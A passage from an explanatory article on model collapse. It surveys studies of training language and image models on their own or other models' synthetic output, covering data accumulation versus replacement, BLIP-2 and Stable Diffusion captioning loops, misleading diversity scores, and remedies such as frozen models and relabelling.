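Under this formula, with 1,000 samples per generation, the chance that two words differ falls by only 1% over ten generations. By then, 84% of the words as rare as "heron" have disappeared. Scores that average over pairs, such as mean pairwise distance, could therefore easily miss this early stage of collapse.

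A large dataset doesn't necessarily protect rare content either. Seddik and colleagues note that *n* is the number of samples for one context, and a dataset with many contexts may have few samples for each. For example, a million captions might include only a few about birds standing in shallow water.

### Replacing the original data or adding to it

In these examples, each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the web when new text appears. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. When they trained a fresh model on only the new stories each round, the error on test stories rose from round to round.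 When they trained it on the new stories and all the earlier ones, the error stayed the same or fell.

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so they ran a control in which the stories were all newly generated but equally numerous. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore matters in addition to having more data. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so this experiment doesn't involve human writing at all.)

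Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where each model supplies slightly noisy training labels for the next. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first. With accumulation, only one part in *i* of the data is new in round *i*, and its noise adds just 1/*i*² as much error. The total can then never exceed

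$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first round. In the control with larger but entirely new datasets, the terms are 1/*i*, and the sum reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

A model's outputs can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator of face images, the model trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Its error also rose slowly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone.

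In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They construct cases that violate some of these assumptions, in which collapse can be arbitrarily fast even though the original data is still in the training set.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the optimists, since they find that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. But they study a different situation and use the word differently. There is no loop. A model trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and "collapse" means that adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops helping. For linear regression on a very large dataset, the extra error is approximately

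$$\zeta\approx p^2 D$$

where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. At 1%, the extra error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. A model would stop improving at that level, but it might take an enormous dataset before anyone noticed.

The crucial assumption is that *D* stays the same as the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the synthetic labels are wrong only because of noise, and larger datasets reduce the effect of noise. A captioner that always calls herons storks would be closer to what Dohmatob and colleagues describe, because adding more of its captions would repeat the same error.

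Their definition of synthetic data is also unusually broad, covering any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, whoever produced it. If the test data consists of annotator captions, alt text written by people would count as synthetic. The result therefore applies to mismatched data in general.

| Work | Training data | Meaning of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seddik and colleagues | Only the previous model's output | One word remains | Certain in the end |
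| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Original data and all later output | Error grows without limit | Doesn't happen in linear regression |
| Barzilai and Shamir | Original data and all later output | Severe loss of performance | Avoidable under standard assumptions, but can be very fast without them |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixture with a fixed synthetic share | More data stops helping | Happens at any fixed share if the synthetic data is systematically different |

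Most of these results are compatible. Replacing the original data with synthetic text is harmful, and keeping the original data limits the harm from noise. Keeping the original data or adding more of the same mixture does not remove a systematic error.

### Two studies from 2026

In the preprint *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study collapse in exponential families, which are models fully described by a few averages, such as how often each word occurs. These models always collapse if they learn by maximum likelihood from their own output alone. Adding one outside data point in every round can prevent this, however much of its own output the model also trains on. So can a prior, which is a built-in preference for certain parameter values, though neither remedy works for every model. The study later appeared in *Physical Review Letters* and made the news in 2026, with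 King's College London announcing it in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*.

Preventing collapse in this sense is a low bar. Suppose a word's true frequency is *q*, and the outside source supplies *m* words per round. Applied to this case, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that over many rounds, the word's frequency *x* in the model follows a distribution proportional to

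$$x^{2mq-1}(1-x)^{2m(1-q)-1}$$

For "heron", with *q* = 0.001 and *m* = 1, the frequency is below its true value about 99% of the time. The one outside word is "heron" only once in 1,000 rounds on average, and the word usually then dies out again. The outside data means that "heron" can always return, but a captioner in this state would almost never mention one. Seddik and colleagues, who also consider how far a model drifts from the original data, recommend using considerably less generated than original data.

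Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from their models. Their result is a good explanation of why outside data has such a large effect when models are trained repeatedly on synthetic data, but it doesn't show how much outside data a captioner needs.

The other study is about the training loss. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes research in *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method and main result match those in *ForTIFAI*. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that a language model is much more confident about text it wrote itself than about unfamiliar text. They therefore ignore every word to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. If *p* is the probability of the correct word and γ the threshold, the loss is

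$$\text{TCE}(p)=\begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p\le\gamma\\ 0 & \text{if } p>\gamma\end{cases}$$

In "The image shows a heron", the model might give "shows" a probability of 0.98 and "heron" a probability of 0.02. Training would skip "shows" and use "heron", which has a loss of 3.9.

The researchers tested this loss on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole dataset and the researchers added one new portion of original text, so the share of original text fell to about a sixth. With the new loss, models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance broke down.

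This delays collapse but doesn't rule it out. In a simulation with a Gaussian, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance considerably, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that the focal loss, which also gives less weight to confident predictions, left a self-trained model underconfident, although rescaling its probabilities largely corrected this.

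Neither study used captions. Ignoring predictable words might well help against stock phrases like "The image shows", but it wouldn't teach a captioner what a heron looks like if no caption mentions one.

### Ten generations of captions and images

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained models that connect images and text on the models' own output. They used 1,000 photographs from COCO with their annotator captions. In one loop, BLIP-2 captioned the photographs and trained on its own captions, repeating this with the same photographs for ten generations. In the other, the image generator Stable Diffusion made pictures from the annotator captions and trained on those pictures.

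Each loop thus kept half of the original data, either the photographs or the captions. The other half was new in every generation.

Hu and colleagues compared each loop with two other kinds of training. One used the annotator captions and real photographs throughout. The other kept reusing the output of the original model, which they call generation 0. This second comparison is especially useful because it also involves synthetic data, but without a loop.

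| | BLIP-2's captions | Stable Diffusion's images |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of CLIP embeddings | Rose steadily | Fell, about four times as fast as with real data |
| Similarity of image and text (CLIP) | Rose until generation 3, then fell | Rose |
| Quality | Less fluent, with more grammatical errors | Further from real photographs |
| Other changes | Larger vocabulary, much higher perplexity | Stronger colours, less background detail |

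Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and here it reflects how uncertain the captioner had become about each word. By generation 10, the captions contained about 200 more distinct words than those from the model trained on annotator captions, and about 100 more than those from the model trained on generation 0's output. The first difference may be partly due to caption length, since BLIP-2's own captions start out much longer than COCO's, so the second is better evidence that repeated training itself increased the number of distinct words.

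As the theory of collapse would suggest, objects and fine details that the captions didn't mention gradually disappeared from the images. This also explains why the images matched their captions better, since a picture of a cat on a car with nothing behind it fits "a cat is sitting on top of a vehicle" well.

Unexpectedly, the generator drew more women after ten generations when asked to draw people in ten occupations, although Hu and colleagues had removed gendered captions from the training data. They suspected that the stronger colours caused this shift, and toning the colours down after each generation reversed it for most occupations.

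Sampling error can't explain most of these changes. With 1,000 samples per generation, the simple formulas predict a loss of about 1% of the variance over ten generations. Errors in learning and generation probably matter much more. In each generation, BLIP-2 was trained on its 1,000 captions about 32 times, which is enough to learn its own mistakes thoroughly.

Hu and colleagues think that the captions became more varied because photographs contain more information than captions, so training on them makes the text more varied. They think short captions have the opposite effect on the images, making them less varied. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The captioner might instead have become more erratic, which would also increase its vocabulary and perplexity.

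### Why diversity scores can rise during collapse

A model can move away from its original data by concentrating on common content or by spreading into wrong content. Suppose that human-written captions continue "a dog runs on the" with the probabilities in the first row, and that two models have drifted from them in different ways:

| | beach | grass | sand | of | seventeen | Effective number of words |
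|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written captions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Concentrated model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Erratic model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The effective number is calculated as in the Vendi score. Both models are worse than the original, but the erratic one scores much higher on diversity. Jangjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which closed loops ended in random output, so the erratic outcome isn't unique to captions.

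A few errors are enough to produce a visible effect. Hu and colleagues evaluated the captions in groups of 200 photographs. If every caption in a group contained a different wrong word, the errors could add 200 words to the group's vocabulary.

Similarity to the image isn't a reliable safeguard. CLIP similarity depends more on objects and their properties than on grammar, so an ungrammatical caption can still score well. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, vocabulary, embedding variance and CLIP similarity all rose during the first three generations, so anyone using only these measures would have concluded that the captions were improving.

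Scores that compare generated captions with annotators' captions were an inconsistent sign of collapse. BLEU-4 fell sharply, while CIDEr rose until generation 5. BLEU-4 also falls with harmless changes of style, so a low score doesn't prove that a caption is ungrammatical.

A more direct check for collapse would be to test whether the captioner still uses particular rare words from the original captions, such as "heron", for the right photographs. Diversity scores can't measure whether words are used for the right photographs.

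### Remedies for a closed loop

Hu and colleagues tried several ways of slowing collapse, with these results after ten generations. Lower FID (distance from real photographs) and higher BLEU-4 are better.

| Training data | Images, FID | Captions, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Generation 0's output, reused | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own output with two generation settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
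| Own output and a similar model's | 207.3 | – |
| Own output and a different model's | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Relabelling by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models trained jointly | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The caption scores are all poor, and even the best BLEU-4 score is only about a third of what single human captions reached in Chen and colleagues' tests. Several differences between the caption scores are small compared with their spread. For example, the basic loop scored 0.017 ± 0.012 and relabelling scored 0.032 ± 0.018, so the evidence that relabelling helps captions is weak. The results for images are clearer.

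Mixing in another model's output helped most. The additional models were frozen, so they did not train on the synthetic data and could not get worse. For images, adding output from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a loop with version 1.4 brought most of the improvement, although the two versions are very similar. Flux.1, which is quite different, improved the score only a little more. A steady supply of images from a model outside the loop may therefore matter more than variety between models.

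Relabelling used a frozen captioner to write new captions for Stable Diffusion's images in every generation, or a frozen image generator to produce new images for BLIP-2's captions. Hu and colleagues argue that relabelling avoids a conflict in the image generator's training, because a new caption can describe a distorted image as it is. Without relabelling, the generator has to connect an increasingly distorted image with a caption that it already associates with a normal one.

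Another experiment added only a few words to each caption. "Synthetic image of" lowered the FID to 244.5, "#" to 245.2, and "A bright image of" to 238.9. The meaning of the added words evidently made little difference, and these gains were much smaller than those from relabelling.

Hu and colleagues tested larger decoding budgets, which spend more computation on each output, only for images, by increasing the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion. In generation 0, using more than 50 steps did not improve the images. But after ten generations, the loops that had used more steps produced better images. Small flaws that hardly affect one generation may add up when the next model learns from them. Whether the same is true of captions is unknown.

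An intermediate level of randomness also worked best. The settings that gave the best quality in generation 0 tended to cause the least collapse later, and simply increasing or reducing variety did not reliably help. Nguyen and colleagues had found something similar in a single round of training, where moderate sampling temperatures gave better CLIP models than low or high ones.

Training BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion jointly was worse than training each in its own loop. BLIP-2 trained on captions of Stable Diffusion's images, Stable Diffusion trained on images generated from BLIP-2's captions, and each learned the other's mistakes. Adding a second model to a loop can therefore slow collapse if that model stays fixed, or speed it up if that model is also being trained.

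Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give a general condition for collapse among models that train on each other's output. They draw the models as points, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. Natural data and frozen models have no incoming arrows and count as stable sources. For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through others, from a model that cannot be reached from any stable source by following the arrows.

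In joint training, BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion learn only from each other's new output, so neither has a stable source to learn from. With relabelling, one of them does. The theory also implies that one stable source may not be enough. A model that learns from both a frozen model and a collapsing one still collapses, because it keeps learning errors from the second. Real photographs aren't a stable source of captions for BLIP-2 either, since a photograph alone doesn't identify which of BLIP-2's captions are wrong.

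Filtering is another possible remedy. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* cites a finding that rejecting bad output with an external verifier brings early gains, but that these level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. This is a concern for CLIP filters, which can let ungrammatical captions through in every generation.

### Several source models against one

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, asked whether synthetic data from several models is better than data from one. Their experiment used text without images and only one round of training, so it tested for a possible early sign of collapse rather than the effect of repeated training. They started with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions and requests with human-written answers, and had twelve language models in three size groups answer the same questions.

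The human answers were more varied than the models' by every measure. Their lexical diversity (100 minus Self-BLEU, in percent) was 89.2, compared with an average of 79.6 for the models. Their semantic diversity (mean pairwise distance) was 0.971, compared with 0.951. But the human answers were also much shorter, averaging 79 tokens compared with 243, and longer texts usually repeat more.

Measuring how vocabulary grows with text length allows a fairer comparison. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law, which describes this growth, to each set of answers and found an exponent of 0.62 for people and 0.53 to 0.58 for the models. According to the fitted curves, a million tokens would contain about 64,000 different words in the human answers and 42,000 to 48,000 in the models' answers. The human answers therefore seem more varied even in the same amount of text. Some of the gap may arise because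 the human text covers more questions, since a million tokens contain about three times as many human answers as synthetic ones.

They then fine-tuned two Llama models on human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on a mixture of answers from four models including Llama. The table gives the average perplexity on human-written test answers, where lower values mean the model predicts human text better. The synthetic answers come from models similar in size to the one being trained.

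| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One model's answers | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models' answers | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The small model became worse at predicting human text after training on its own answers and better after training on the mixture. Training on human answers improved it even more, which is unsurprising because the test answers came from the same dataset.

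The effect on the models' own writing was less consistent. For the small model, the mixture increased lexical diversity within answers (75.5 versus 73.1) but not between answers (53.0 versus 53.7). For the large model, it increased both. Semantic diversity didn't change significantly for either model.

The number of sources may not have caused these improvements. The single source was always a Llama model, so in the table each model was trained on its own answers, while the mixture also contained answers from three other model families. Training on answers from any one of those families might have helped as much. Fine-tuning a model only on Qwen's answers would show whether the benefit comes from variety or from avoiding the model's own output. The same question applies to Hu and colleagues' mixtures and to mixtures of captioners used to train an image generator in a single round.

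### One round of training on another model's captions

Training a new CLIP model on a billion web images captioned by BLIP-2 doesn't create a closed loop, because BLIP-2 doesn't train on the result and CLIP doesn't write captions that could train its successor. In Wu and colleagues' terms, BLIP-2 is a stable source. If BLIP-2 can't distinguish herons from storks, CLIP may learn the same confusion, but the error doesn't grow over generations.

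A single round of training on synthetic text can still go wrong, since text that omits names and facts limits what a model can learn. *Strong Model Collapse* is relevant here because a captioner's systematic errors don't average out as the dataset grows. Results from repeated self-training, such as ten generations on 1,000 photographs, are much less relevant to the value of one set of captions from a stronger model.

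One round of self-training isn't necessarily harmful. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, captions from the first few generations had higher CLIP similarity to the photographs than captions produced after training on annotator captions. They suggest using synthetic data in this way to improve alignment, as long as the loop stays short. However, other measures of caption quality were already lower in those generations.

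The line between one-off and repeated training on synthetic text is not always clear. An early version of PerceptionLM captioned videos that were used to train later versions, which amounts to one round of repeated training, although the training data also included human-labelled examples. Repetition can also happen through the web, if people publish captions from one model and another developer collects them as alt text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite an analysis that found synthetic content in LAION-5B, a large collection of web images and text.

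New captions on the web mostly add to the old ones instead of replacing them, so the accumulation setting studied by Gerstgrasser and colleagues matches the web more closely than replacement does. But developers often recaption whole collections and discard the alt text. If they repeatedly train each new captioner on the previous one's captions, they recreate the replacement loop even though the original text is still available.
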